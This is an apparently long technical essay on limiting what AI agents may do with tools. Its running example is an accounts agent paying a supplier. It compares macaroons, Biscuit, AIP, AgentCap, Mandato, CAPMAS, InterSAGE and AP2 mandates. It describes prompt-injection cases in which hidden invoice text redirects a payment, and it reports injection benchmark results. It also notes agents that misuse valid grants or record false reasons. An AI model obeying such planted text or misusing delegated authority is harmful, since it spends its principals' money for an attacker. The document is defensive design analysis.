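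*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term ambient authority for permission that a program exercises without selecting it, and compares it to a door that has no key and opens for the right people. An agent on a manager's computer with a saved bank password has ambient authority over the account. If an invoice contains a hidden line asking for the balance to be sent to a new account, and the model obeys, the bank will accept the payment because the login is valid. The agent has used the manager's permission to do what the invoice's author wanted. An agent can also misread honest text. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed cases in which its agents had read routine instructions as permission they did not have.

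### Joining the name to the permission

Hardy's solution was to give the compiler an unforgeable reference to STAT and have the customer supply another reference for the debugging output. Each reference identifies a file and permits the compiler to write to it. A customer who has no reference to BILL cannot supply one, so the attack fails.

A reference of this kind is a capability. Miller and colleagues describe it as designation joined to authority, meaning that whatever identifies the resource also carries permission to use it. Miller's 2006 dissertation, *Robust Composition*, develops the idea further. *Vouchsafe* (Kuri, 2025) summarises the dissertation's model as one in which programs get authority by possessing references, so a designer limits what programs can do by controlling which references each one receives. The dissertation also distinguishes a program's own permissions from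 the effects it can cause, including those it causes through other programs.

The usual alternative to capabilities is an access list, which records who may use each resource. Rajani, Garg and Rezk's *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* proves that the two kinds of system are fundamentally different, even though both can describe the same table of permissions, in which each row is a user's capabilities and each column is a file's access list. According to Miller and colleagues, the difference matters in practice because, with an access list, a program names the resource and the system looks up the permission separately. A name supplied by one party can then be combined with another party's permission, which is how the customer got at BILL.

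Each entry on an access list also needs a name, so administrators usually list people or accounts rather than individual running programs. If an agent starts a helper program that runs for two minutes, the helper will probably have all of the agent's permissions unless somebody creates an account for it.

OAuth, a standard that many websites use to give apps limited access, lies in between. A server issues a token with scopes, such as a hypothetical `payments:write`. That is narrower than a password, but it would allow a payment of 4,800 euros to a stranger as well as one of 480 euros to Harlan Paper. Extensions to OAuth can carry more detailed permissions, but *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) points out that only the authorisation server can narrow an OAuth token, so an agent that wants to give its helper less access than it has must go back to the server. MCP supports OAuth but doesn't require it.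 Prakash cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 MCP servers by the security company Knostic, which found no authentication on any of them.

Capabilities make confusion avoidable, but a program can still use them carelessly. Miller and colleagues warn against a program that holds many capabilities and tries each one until a request succeeds. Alan Karp gives a subtler example in the online discussion *Designating the resource with certificate capabilities* (2026). Bob has permission from Alice to query a resource and permission from Carol to update it. He then calls a service that takes two inputs. He wants to use the query permission for one input and the update permission for the other, but both permissions name the same resource, so he cannot specify which permission goes with which input. The accounts agent would have a similar problem if it held permission from the finance manager to pay suppliers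 and permission from the personnel director to pay salaries, both from the same bank account.

### Narrowing a payment with a macaroon

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token whose authority its holder can narrow without contacting the issuer. The token relies on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key and a message into a short code. In practice, nobody can compute the code without the key or recover the key from the code.

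Suppose the payment firm issues a macaroon for payments from the company's account. It picks a secret root key and an identifier for the token, and computes

sig₀ = HMAC(root key, identifier).

The finance manager's software receives the identifier and sig₀. It then adds three restrictions, using each signature as the key for the next:

- sig₁ = HMAC(sig₀, "the payee is Harlan Paper")
- sig₂ = HMAC(sig₁, "the amount is at most 500 euros")
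- sig₃ = HMAC(sig₂, "the time is before 15:00 on 14 September")

At 14:00 the software gives the accounts agent the identifier, the three restrictions and sig₃, but none of the earlier signatures. When the agent requests a payment, the firm looks up the root key, repeats the four calculations and compares the result with sig₃. It also checks that the payment satisfies all three restrictions.

A toy function shows why the agent cannot remove one. Each text is represented by a number, and the code is the remainder when key² + message is divided by 97.

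| Message | Calculation | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier (5), with root key 23 | 23² + 5 = 534 | 49 |
| Payee (11) | 49² + 11 = 2,412 | 84 |
| Amount (20) | 84² + 20 = 7,076 | 92 |
| Time (31) | 92² + 31 = 8,495 | 56 |

The agent holds the four messages and the signature 56. If it deletes the time limit, the firm will calculate 92, which doesn't match 56, and reject the token. To replace the signature with 92, the agent would have to find a number whose square leaves 25 (56 − 31) when divided by 97. With such small numbers, it can try them all and find 5 and 92. With real HMAC, no computer could complete the search.

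The agent can easily add a restriction because it has the signature, which serves as the key. To limit the token to one invoice (8), it calculates 56² + 8 = 3,144, which leaves a remainder of 40. Adding "at most 5,000 euros" would not let the agent spend more, because the firm requires every restriction to hold and the 500-euro limit is still there. Security engineers call this one-way narrowing "attenuation".

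These three restrictions still allow the agent to pay Harlan Paper 500 euros twenty times before 15:00. To prevent that, the firm has to keep count or accept the token only once.

A macaroon can also require proof from somebody else, such as proof that the manager has approved the invoice. The manager's software creates a fresh key and puts two encrypted copies of it into the restriction, one for an approval service and one for the payment firm. Once the manager approves, the service uses the key to make a second macaroon, which the agent presents with the original. The firm decrypts its own copy of the key and checks the second macaroon without any dealings with the approval service. The second macaroon can expire within seconds, so the agent cannot save an approval for later.

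### Tokens that anyone can check

Checking a macaroon requires the root key, and anyone with that key can also make new macaroons. If the company wanted its own enforcement point to check the token before the call went out, the payment firm would have to share the key, which would also let the company forge tokens.

Biscuit, a token format that is now an Eclipse Foundation project, avoids this with public-key signatures. The issuer signs the initial block of permissions with its private key and includes a new public key in the block. The holder receives the matching private key and can use it to sign another block with further restrictions and another new public key. Anyone who knows the issuer's public key can check the initial block, use the key inside it to check the next block, and so on to the end. A later holder cannot remove the last block, because the shortened token would need a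 private key that only the previous holder had.

Birgisson and colleagues' examples of macaroon restrictions include time limits and ranges of values, although Prakash also criticises the restrictions as too simple to express time limits or budgets. The stronger argument for Biscuit is that outsiders can check its tokens. Madden (2024) also criticises macaroons for having no official standard.

### Stolen tokens

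Macaroons and Biscuit tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. The April worm that collected MCP configuration files targeted bearer credentials.

Some operating systems built on capabilities keep them apart from ordinary data, so a program cannot copy one into a file or an email. A token sent over the internet lacks this defence because it is ordinary data. If the token ends up in the model's context, a planted instruction might get the model to repeat the token to a stranger, so the software around the model should hold the token and attach it to calls.

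The issuer can also bind a token to its holder by naming the holder's public key in the token. Madden lists `cnf`, the OAuth field for such a key, among the restrictions a macaroon can carry. The holder must then sign each request with the matching private key, so a thief who has copied only the token cannot use it. The signature should cover the particular request and its time, or the thief could reuse an old signature. A thief who also steals the private key can do everything the holder could, which is a reason to keep the key in a chip that won't release it.

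Binding a token to its holder improves the record of delegation. A helper can't use a token bound to the agent, so the agent has to issue a new one in the helper's name, and each handover leaves a trace. Binding doesn't help with confused deputies, because in those cases the rightful holder makes the harmful request.

### AIP: a record of each handover

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), published in March 2026, uses Biscuit for agents that pass work to one another. Whoever starts the task signs an initial block that sets the permitted tools, a spending limit, an expiry time and a maximum number of handovers. Each agent that passes on the work adds a signed block with the next agent's name, the permissions it passes on and a reason. Prakash calls the result an invocation-bound capability token and gives this example:

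| Block | Signed by | Contents | Spending limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The root authority | All tools, up to three handovers | $5.00 |
| 1 | The coordinating agent | Search and browse | $0.50 |
| 2 | A research agent | Search only | $0.10 |
| 3 | A temporary helper | Work completed, at a cost of $0.03 | None |

An investigator can see from this who gave which permission to whom and for what stated purpose. The last block is only the helper's own account of its work, unless another party checks the result and signs too.

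The spending limits don't cap total spending, because the verifier keeps no running total. The helper could spend the full five dollars in fifty ten-cent purchases. Prakash leaves tracking the total to the surrounding software.

Prakash tried six kinds of attack 100 times each: using a tool outside the permissions, delegating work too many times, presenting an expired token, signing with the wrong key, altering a token, and leaving the reason blank. AIP rejected all 600 attempts. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the kinds but not the excess delegation or the blank reasons, because they have no rules about either.

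These tests confirm that the software enforces its own rules. The total of 600 adds little evidence, because when a check gives the same answer every time, we learn about as much from one trial as from a hundred. A dishonest agent could also get past the rule on reasons by writing a false reason. Prakash accepts that AIP doesn't stop an agent from misusing permissions it has, or a thief from replaying a copied token before it expires.

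### AgentCap: permission for one call

In *AGENTCAP*, a design by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), an agent starts a task with no standing permission to use its tools. The model proposes a call and states its purpose. A policy engine outside the model compares the request with a written policy and issues a short-lived token if the request complies. A gateway checks the token just before the call reaches the tool. As with any enforcement point, this works only if the agent has no other route to the tool.

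The token has thirteen fields:

| Purpose | Fields |
|---|---|
| Whose token it is | Token number, agent, session |
| What it permits | Action, resource, declared purpose |
| How long it lasts | Time of issue, expiry, number of calls |
| Conditions of issue | The agent's trust score, permissions it must already hold, permissions it may not combine |
| Evidence | A reference to the logged decision |

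In the example policy for a bank transfer, the token is valid for one call within 30 seconds. The agent must already have permission to read the balance, and the declared purpose must be to pay a bill or send a payment. The model supplies that purpose, so it is not proof of the model's reasons.

The recipient must also pass a test that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao call argument provenance. The policy marks the user's instruction as trusted and the free text of documents as untrusted, and the engine tracks where each value appeared. If the manager writes "pay Harlan Paper 480 euros" and the invoice contains a hidden instruction to send the money to Marlow Trading, the engine blocks a transfer to Marlow because the name appears only in untrusted text. A similar rule would have stopped the compiler in "The Confused Deputy" from overwriting the billing file BILL.

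The rule is awkward for less specific instructions. If the manager writes "pay this month's invoices", every payee's name comes from an invoice, and the engine will block every payment unless the company marks its supplier list as trusted. The example policy also would not catch a false amount, because it checks only the recipient.

An agent can delegate its token to another agent in the same session. The delegated token must keep the same action and resource, cannot allow more calls or have a longer lifetime, and must permit fewer further handovers. Because the resource cannot change, the accounts agent cannot narrow a general payment permission to one supplier, although it could with a macaroon.

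A more basic difference from Hardy's capabilities is that the model in AgentCap writes a name, which the engine then allows or rejects, much as with an access list. Hardy's customer would have handed over a reference to the output file along with the request. Argument provenance partly makes up for the missing reference by checking where the name came from.

The trust score starts at 0.8. Each refusal multiplies it by 0.7, and each normal result adds 1% of the remaining distance to 1. The example policy requires a score of 0.8 for a transfer, so a single refusal, which lowers the score to 0.56, blocks transfers until the agent has had 79 normal results. As a side effect, someone who can plant text that provokes one refused call could temporarily stop the company from paying its suppliers.

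### How AgentCap did in tests

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao used two sets of simulated tasks in which attackers plant instructions in what the agent reads. AgentDojo has 949 attacked cases in banking, travel, messaging and office work, and InjecAgent has 1,054. In the table, usefulness is the percentage of the user's tasks that the agent completed despite the attack.

| Tasks and model | Successful attacks, unprotected | Successful attacks, AgentCap | Usefulness, unprotected | Usefulness, AgentCap |
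|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 73.61% | 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 75.68% | 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 74.10% | 69.92% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 72.96% | 69.92% |

AgentCap never reduced usefulness under attack by more than 4.18 percentage points, but in one of the tests without attacks it lowered GPT-5.4's completion rate on AgentDojo tasks by 7.2 points.

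The policies alone do not explain the zeros. Some of the attacks that succeeded against GPT-4o used inputs that the policies did not protect, or document fields that they had not marked as untrusted. Others only aimed to change what the model wrote, which no check on tool calls can prevent. GPT-5.4 ran under the same policies, with the same gaps, but no attack got through them, so part of the difference must come from how the two models behaved.

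Each figure comes from a single run. Even if the 949 cases were a random sample of possible attacks, a true success rate of about 0.3% could still produce no successes. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao have not yet tested attackers who adapt to the defence, and such attackers would look for successful attacks that the 949 cases missed.

The AgentCap evaluation used policies written by hand from the descriptions of the tools and tasks, and frozen before the runs. A company would rarely know its agents' tasks so precisely in advance. Progent, a rival system that has a model write the policy for each task, let through about as many attacks on GPT-4o as AgentCap did, but completed only 59.64% of the attacked tasks, compared with AgentCap's 74.88%. Progent's policies often blocked harmless calls that the model had not predicted.

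People make mistakes in policies too, and AgentCap includes a program that looks for them. In a customer-service policy, it found that no agent could delete a customer because two rules contradicted each other.

It is hard to tell which part of AgentCap contributed most to its results, because nobody reran the benchmarks with one part removed at a time. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao did test 23 variations of the trust score's settings. Depending on the settings, the agent lost all its permissions after one to ten suspicious results, and none of the variations blocked the legitimate request in the test. A small separate scenario is more informative. A version with only expiry times and call limits let eight calls through before the allowance ran out, whereas the full system blocked all three malicious calls and still finished the task. Short-lived tokens alone probably do little to stop attacks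 that use planted instructions, because these attacks usually happen while the token is valid.

### Mandato: a signature from the principal

*Mandato* (Racioppi, August 2026) is a design based on the mandate in Italian civil law, a contract under which one person acts on another's behalf. Its mandates are files that a computer can check. Each one specifies the agent, the tools it may use, limits on their inputs, and the mandate's start and end dates. It also names the principal, whose identity a recognised certificate must confirm, and carries the principal's signature.

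The principal marks each permission as automatic, subject to confirmation, or forbidden. Software between the agent and its tools then decides on each call:

- **Permit** if the call fits a valid permission marked automatic.
- **Escalate** to a person if it fits one that requires confirmation.
- **Deny** in every other case.

If the finance manager allows payments of up to 1,000 euros automatically and up to 5,000 euros with confirmation, the accounts agent can pay 480 euros by itself, needs confirmation to pay 4,800, and cannot pay 12,000. The decision does not involve a language model. An agent may pass on part of its mandate if the principal allows this, but it cannot turn a permission that requires confirmation into an automatic one.

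As written, the rule can permit an action that one entry forbids if another entry allows it. Suppose that during a dispute the manager forbids payments to Harlan Paper but leaves the general permission for payments up to 1,000 euros in place. A payment of 480 euros to Harlan Paper fits both entries, and the formula permits it because one of them is automatic. A safer rule would check for prohibitions first.

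Unlike AIP, Mandato can limit the total an agent spends over a period. Racioppi has not settled how such a limit should work when several agents share a mandate. The system is still being built, and Racioppi reports no test results, only a plan to measure its speed and the completeness of its logs.

### Limits on authority do not improve judgement

None of these tokens stops an agent from making a bad decision within the token's limits, such as paying a fake invoice. Racioppi writes that the constraints "bound authority, not judgment".

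Tokens limit the damage a bad decision can do. A deceived agent with a saved bank password could lose everything in the account, but with a token for a single payment of up to 500 euros, it could lose only that amount. If the token also specified the supplier's account number, the money would at least go to the supplier.

This benefit depends on somebody setting narrow limits for each task, which also takes judgement. If the manager reads every invoice before issuing a token, the agent saves little work. If the model requests its own tokens and software grants them automatically, a deceived model will request the wrong ones. One solution is to set the limits before the agent has read anything an attacker could have written.

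*CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) takes this approach. When a user asks a question, a small language model compares its meaning with descriptions of all the available permissions and picks the few best matches among those the user has. For "Salary of Project Phoenix lead?" it would pick access to the project list and to personnel records. A central server puts these permissions into a macaroon, and the agents can then only narrow them.

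In a test with more than 3,100 possible permissions, the method found every permission a request needed in about 91% of cases and none of them in 2.1%. It left out 99.5% of the unnecessary ones. The permissions can also be too broad. For example, access to personnel records includes the chief executive's salary. Veski and colleagues add a language model that compares the final action with the original question, but an attacker might deceive that model too.

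Their basic design assumes that the agents' software is honest. With HMAC signatures, a verifier can detect whether somebody has removed a restriction but can't tell who added one, so a malicious agent could enter a more privileged agent's name in the chain. For open networks, they suggest signed blocks like those in Biscuit.

### Where a chain of authority begins

Tallam proposes that when work passes through a chain of agents, the last agent should have only the permissions that every agent in the chain has. If the manager may pay up to 10,000 euros, the accounts agent up to 1,000 and its helper up to 500, the helper can pay up to 500.

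This rule would have protected Tymshare's billing records, because the customer had no right to write to BILL. But the customer presumably had no right to write to STAT either, so the rule would also have stopped the compiler from recording its statistics. A tax adviser's agent would have the same problem, since companies hire advisers partly for access they lack. Hardy's approach suits such cases better. The agent would use the company's token to read the invoice and its own token to search the register, and would keep the two tokens separate.

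However the permissions combine, every chain begins with a grant that no earlier token supports.

| Design | Who makes the first grant | How a verifier recognises it |
|---|---|---|
| Macaroons | The service that will carry out the action | By its own secret key |
| AIP | The person or system that starts the task | By a public key, often one published on a website |
| AgentCap | A policy engine that follows the developer's policy | By the engine's public key |
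| CAPMAS | A central server, after the user logs in | By the server's secret key |
| Mandato | A named principal | By a certificate of identity |

Only Mandato requires a signature tied to a verified legal identity. In Prakash's main example, "the human's system" signs the initial block, so anyone who gets into that system can sign too. Veski and colleagues describe an earlier proposal by South and others in which the user signs a delegation token that refers to both the user's identity and the agent's.

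Publishing keys on a website creates another weakness. An agent's identity document contains both a signature and the public key for checking it, so an attacker who takes over the site could replace both. Prakash argues that the attacker cannot forge the document without the agent's private key, but this protects only verifiers that have stored the old public key.

A genuine signature from the finance manager doesn't show that the manager had the right to give the permission. The manager might sign a mandate for 50,000 euros when the company's board has set a limit of 10,000. The board could sign a grant to the manager, but that extends the chain by one step, and the chain must still end at a trust root. Kuri leaves the choice of that root to the verifier. For a company account, the bank would probably choose as it does now, by asking for documents that show who may act for the company.

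## The three methods applied to the same payment

At 14:00 on 14 September, the accounts agent pays Harlan Paper 480 euros through version 4.2 of `send_payment`. If everyone involved had adopted code signing, build attestation and capability tokens, three records would accompany the call. In the simplified versions below, labels such as D1 stand for long hashes.

### The records for one call

The payment firm signed the first record when it released the version:

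```
tool:        send_payment, version 4.2
definition:  hash D1
package:     hash F1
signed by:   the payment firm's key, 2 March 2026
```

The build service produced the second, which uses the main fields of the SLSA format:

```
subject:               the package with hash F1
builder:               the hosted build service
externalParameters:    the payment firm's repository, branch main
resolvedDependencies:  source version C1 and the libraries used
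signed by:             the build workflow's short-lived key
log entry:             proof of inclusion in Sigstore's log
timestamp:             2 March 2026, from a timestamp authority
```

The log entry comes in the same file as the signature, as an example in Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* shows. According to NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*, entries in the new version of the log no longer carry a signed time, so the timestamp is separate. Without the timestamp, nobody could confirm that the workflow signed before its ten-minute certificate expired.

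The third record is the finance manager's grant. Its contents follow the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced for purchases by agents. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body for authentication standards, is drawing on AP2 to develop a common standard.

```
granted by:     the finance manager's key
agent:          the accounts agent's public key
allowed payee:  Harlan Paper
amount range:   0 to 50,000 cents, EUR
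expires:        14 September 2026, 15:00
```

AP2 calls this an open mandate. The agent adds and signs a closed mandate for exactly 48,000 cents to Harlan Paper. A verifier can trace the closed mandate to the agent's key, and that key to the manager's signature. However, AP2 also accepts a signature from a trusted company that provides the agent, and the sample in AP2's *Payment Mandate* appears to have one. The trail would then end at that company, and investigators would have to take its word that the manager agreed.

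### The combined check

The payment should go ahead only if all of these conditions hold:

| Condition | Who supplies the evidence | Who verifies it |
|---|---|---|
| The payment firm's pinned key signed the release | The payment firm | The company's enforcement point |
| The current definition has the approved hash | The tool's server, and the company's record of approvals | The company's enforcement point |
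| A trusted builder made the package from the firm's repository, and the log includes the attestation | The build service and Sigstore | The hosting company, before it installs the package |
| The grant leads back to the manager, is still valid, and belongs to the agent that signed the request | The manager's software and the agent | The enforcement point, then the payment firm |
| The payee and amount are within the grant | The agent, in its call | The enforcement point, then the payment firm |

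AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires deterministic code for all such checks, even in services that otherwise use a language model. In Prakash's AIP, the server returns one class of error for an invalid token and another for a valid token that doesn't permit the call. Logs that keep this distinction would help investigators see why a payment failed.

The build condition is the hardest for the company to rely on. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of AP2, requires each verifier to do its own checks rather than rely solely on another party's word. But the company never receives the package for a hosted tool, so it has to take the hosting company's word.

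### What happens when one thing goes wrong

The table changes one thing at a time. The last column combines the two conditions on the grant.

| What goes wrong | Pinned key | Approved definition | Build attestation | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An impostor offers a copy of the tool | Fails | Passes | Not checked | Passes |
| The provider alters the definition after approval | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
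| An intruder hijacks the build | Passes | Passes | Depends on the builder | Passes |
| The genuine provider acts in bad faith | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| A document contains a planted supplier name | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| The manager grants too much | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The agent knowingly misuses a valid grant | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

**Impostor.** An exact copy of the definition has the same hash, so only the key reveals the impostor. Nobody checks the attestation because that is the hosting company's job, and the impostor hosts its own tool. Even for packages that customers install themselves, SLSA doesn't yet cover attackers who trick somebody into using the wrong package. The grant passes because it describes the payment, not the tool that makes it. AP2's optional constraint listing the permitted payment services would help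 here.

**Altered definition.** The provider signs the new definition with its usual key, so the signature is valid. Only the comparison with the approved hash reveals the change.

**Hijacked build.** The payment firm unknowingly signs the corrupted package. If the intruder swapped the package after the build, its hash won't match the attestation. If the intruder interfered with the build itself, the attestation can still be valid, as in the TanStack attack, and the package can pass verification unless the verifier accepts only well-isolated builders.

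In the **bad faith** case, all the records are accurate and the tool is still harmful. Limiting what a tool may contact helps only partly. Aun and colleagues generated 91 variants of tools with hidden code and found that a list of permitted destinations stopped all 71 that sent data to an attacker's server, but none of the 20 that sent data to a permitted destination. The bank is a permitted destination for a payment tool, so such a list would not stop a harmful tool from sending data there.

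The grant has a further weakness if the tool is hijacked or dishonest. The enforcement point may approve a request to pay Harlan Paper, but the tool can then send the bank a request to pay somebody else. The payment firm's own check doesn't help, because the fault is in the firm's software. A party beyond the tool has to check the grant as well. In AP2, the organisation that supplies the payment credential checks it, and so does the card network if there is one.

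If the agent follows a hidden instruction in an invoice to pay Marlow Trading, the call fails because the grant names Harlan Paper as the payee. The grant blocks the payment only because the manager fixed the payee before the agent read the invoice. In AP2, the agent normally drafts the mandate and the user approves it on a trusted screen. An agent that has already read the hidden instruction may draft a mandate for Marlow Trading, and if the manager approves it, the payment will pass every check.

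Aviv and colleagues conclude that valid signatures do not ensure that a payment reflects what the user wanted. They identified 48 threats to AP2, rated eight of them high-risk in at least one type of deployment, and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. They found no complete public deployment to study, so they built their own. Their demonstrations therefore show that the attacks are possible, but not how common they would be.

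*Agentic AI Defense* (2026) proposes tracking the origin of individual values. If the agent reads an invoice number from a scanned document, that number cannot trigger a payment until a person or a policy explicitly marks it as trusted. The system logs that decision and the number's origin. This would give the manager a chance to notice Marlow Trading, although someone who approves dozens of values a day may stop reading them.

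**Excessive grant.** Suppose the manager wants to allow 500 euros. AP2 counts in cents, so the correct limit is 50,000. If the manager's software treats that figure as euros, it will create a grant for 50,000 euros with a genuine signature. This mistake is easy to make, since AP2's own documentation defines the limit as a whole number of cents but gives an example maximum of 100.50.

**Deliberate misuse.** The agent could deliberately pay Harlan Paper 480 euros for a duplicate invoice. The records would look the same as those for an honest payment. AP2 forbids an agent from presenting a new mandate unless it has received a rejection of the previous one, but a dishonest agent can ignore that rule. The verifier therefore has to keep a record of the grants it has already accepted.

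### Records about a tool and records about a right

The publisher's signature and the build attestation describe the tool, so the same records from 2 March could accompany any number of payments by any number of companies. The manager's grant gives one agent the right to make certain payments for one company until 15:00. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, also treats authorisation as a separate layer from checks on a tool's provenance.

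Because of this difference, the payment firm can publish its attestation in a public log, where a thief gains nothing by copying it, but a public log of grants would reveal whom the company pays and how much. AP2 therefore lets the agent show each verifier only the constraints that verifier needs. If the payment firm revokes its signing key, every customer may have to stop using the tool, whereas the manager can cancel one grant without affecting anyone else.

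### Valid records in the wrong combination

All five conditions can hold for a payment that nobody approved. Suppose version 4.3 of `send_payment` adds an option, on by default, that turns a payment into a monthly standing order. The company's treasury department approves 4.3 for its own agent. Later, the company's software mistakenly sends the accounts agent's call to 4.3.

The payment firm signed 4.3, a trusted builder made it, and its definition is on the company's list of approved ones. The manager's grant is also valid, and 480 euros to Harlan Paper is within its limits. But the manager issued the grant with 4.2 in mind and had no reason to forbid standing orders, so the company will now pay 5,760 euros a year instead of 480 once.

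The check needs a sixth condition, that the grant names the exact release that will handle the call. The manager's software could put a hash of the payment firm's signed release record into the grant. That record contains both D1 and F1, so one hash covers the definition and the package. The enforcement point would compare this hash with the release it is about to call and refuse 4.3.

AP2 already uses this technique for purchases. Its payment mandate contains a hash of the order that the seller signed, so nobody can apply the mandate to a different order. Aviv and colleagues cite earlier research that found ways to reuse AP2's first mandates or attach them to other transactions.

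However, AP2's payment mandate has no field for the tool's version. Acharya and Gupta's capability specifies the tool, the permitted inputs, the type of operation and an expiry time, but the version is in a separate record. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for networks of agents, recommends that every directory entry for a tool include its server, package version and hash, and a grant could refer to such an entry. Zhou's certificate would reveal the switch to 4.3, because its hash covers the version of every tool the agent has, but it applies to the agent as a whole and contains nothing about this payment.

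When grants are tied to releases, each update invalidates the grants for the previous version. This hardly matters for a grant that lasts an hour. With a year-long grant, the manager would have to sign again after every update, or tie the grant to the payment firm's key and accept any later release the firm signs. For a hosted tool, the comparison is only as reliable as the evidence of which release is running.

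### InterSAGE: limits that start with the developer

In the designs so far, the narrowing of permissions begins with the principal or the service that grants access. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a design from August 2026, begins with the developer of the agent. It narrows permissions in four stages:

1. The developer declares the most that the agent may do, such as read files, fetch web pages, send email and make payments.
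2. The company that operates the agent selects some of these, perhaps reading files and making payments.
3. A central registry confirms that the developer declared everything the company selected, and signs the result into the agent's identity card.
4. When two agents begin a session, they get only the permissions that both their cards allow, minus any that the responding agent's policy excludes.

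If the tax adviser's agent may read files and fetch web pages, its session with the accounts agent will allow only reading files.

The early stages limit the damage from an excessive grant. If an administrator mistakenly gives the agent every permission, the agent still cannot send email, because the signed card doesn't allow it. Zou and colleagues also argue that a thief with the operating company's credentials could not exceed the developer's limits, whereas in AIP a thief with the root issuer's credentials could create a token with full permissions.

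But the permissions are broad classes, such as `fs.read` for reading files. They include no amounts, so the mistaken grant of 50,000 euros would pass. Zou and colleagues regard AP2 as complementary, and it could supply a payment limit. Developers may also declare more permissions than an agent needs so that they can sell it to more customers.

InterSAGE partly ties permission to the tool. The provider gives each agent a signed credential that contains the tool's address and a hash of its interface. Before starting a session, another agent checks who signed the credential, whether it belongs to the agent presenting it, whether the tool needs more permissions than the card allows, and whether the credential is still valid. The hash doesn't cover the tool's software. The session token, as described, contains permissions, a shared secret and an expiry time but no tool hash, so a change to the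 tool during a session could go unnoticed.

The shared secret is safe only if something else encrypts the messages the agents use to create it. Each agent sends the other a random number and a signature on it, and both compute the secret by hashing these four values together. Anyone who reads the messages can do the same calculation, and Zou and colleagues assume an attacker who can intercept all network traffic.

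Zou and colleagues have so far presented a design and an argument for it. They leave formal proofs, speed measurements, implementation details and simulated attacks to later work. They rate InterSAGE above seven other systems, based on how the designs should behave rather than on tests. The registry is also a trust root, and they acknowledge that theft of its key would be catastrophic.

The misuse of valid permissions is outside InterSAGE's scope. If the accounts agent knowingly pays a duplicate invoice, InterSAGE will allow the payment but add a signed entry to a log in which each entry contains the hash of the one before. The agent cannot later alter the entry unnoticed, so the finance manager can prove which agent made the payment.

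## What it costs to check every action

Computers check the accounts agent's payment of 480 euros by verifying a few signatures, comparing some hashes and reading a grant, which takes too little time for anyone to notice. Checking causes bigger problems when it blocks a genuine tool, when people have to write rules or answer prompts, and when an honest publisher can't supply the record.

### Computing time

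Prakash timed AIP, whose tokens record each handover of authority between agents. A tool call took 0.301 ms without authentication and 0.22 ms longer with an AIP token. The relative increase is large only because the client and server ran on the same computer, which made the call itself almost instant. In another test, one agent passed work to a second, and both used a real language model. AIP took 2.35 ms of the 2,749 ms total, or 0.086%. This is an average of only ten runs, but the models took about a thousand times as long as AIP, so more runs would hardly change the conclusion.

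AIP is fast partly because the verifier doesn't have to ask an authorisation server about each call. If it had to query a revocation service every time, waiting for the reply could take far longer than all the cryptography.

In Zhou's basic design, verifying an agent's chain of certificates takes 97 microseconds, or about 33 microseconds per signature. A version with privacy features takes 13.8 ms, because the agent proves that its certificate permits the action without revealing the rest, such as its full list of tools. Producing that proof takes the agent another 14.7 ms. With the basic design, all the checks together add about 0.62 ms to a tool call, which ordinarily takes 50 to 500 ms. Most of the added time is spent writing the log entry.

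At 200 calls a day, the basic checks would take the accounts agent about an eighth of a second a day, or about six seconds with the privacy features. Prakash and Zhou each measured their own prototypes on their own computers, so a busy company server might be slower, but it would have to be about a hundred times slower before anyone waiting for a payment noticed.

### Genuine releases that a rule blocks

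The best evidence on wrongly blocked work comes from pnpm, a program that installs JavaScript packages. Since November 2025, it has had an optional rule that refuses a release with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier release of the same package. The strongest evidence is publication by a build workflow that the project has registered with npm, followed by build provenance, and then no evidence. A release uploaded with a stolen password often lacks such evidence, so the rule can block it, but the rule can also block an urgent fix that a maintainer publishes by hand.

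*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested the rule on the latest versions of 1,997 packages. pnpm refused to install 1.6% of the 1,000 most popular packages and 7.6% of 997 recently updated ones.

One release caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages. In June 2023, the maintainers of semver, a library with about a billion downloads a week, fixed a security flaw and published the fix with provenance. A month later, a maintainer added the fix to an older line of the software and published it by hand as version 6.3.1, without provenance. pnpm now rejects version 6.3.1 as a "possible package takeover", which blocks the security fix and any package that needs that version.

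Even a low block rate can add up across an agent's tools. If an agent has 50 tools and each has an independent 1.6% chance of being blocked, the chance that at least one is blocked is 1 − 0.984⁵⁰, or about 55%.

Real failures aren't independent. All 16 packages were tools for building, checking or testing JavaScript, so a coding agent might lose several at once while the accounts agent lost none. Most of the failures also had the same cause, so an exemption for semver 6.3.1 might fix 14 of them. That would leave a block rate of 0.2%, and the same calculation for 50 tools would give about 10%.

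But exemptions can let attackers in. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public projects that use the rule, and 37.1% of them exempt some releases. In 290 projects, the exemption covers a whole package, which is risky. For example, the maintainers of axios, a popular library for web requests, published version 0.30.3 without provenance, so pnpm blocks it. Anyone who exempted all of axios to install that version would also have accepted version 0.30.4, which an attacker published in March 2026.

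The rule also catches few attacks. Of 1,654 npm packages that attackers had compromised, only 17.5% had earlier evidence to compare the malicious release against, and two large campaigns account for about half of those. Santos-Grueiro also reconstructed 12 attacks, in which the rule flags 17 of 41 malicious releases. The attackers could have got 15 of those 17 through by adding evidence. In most cases, they could have built the release in their own repository, because the rule checks whether provenance exists but not which repository it names.

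A stricter rule that accepts only the project's usual repository would close that gap. But it would still reject at least 31 of the 34 releases that caused the blocked installs, unless maintainers published their fixes through the usual workflow.

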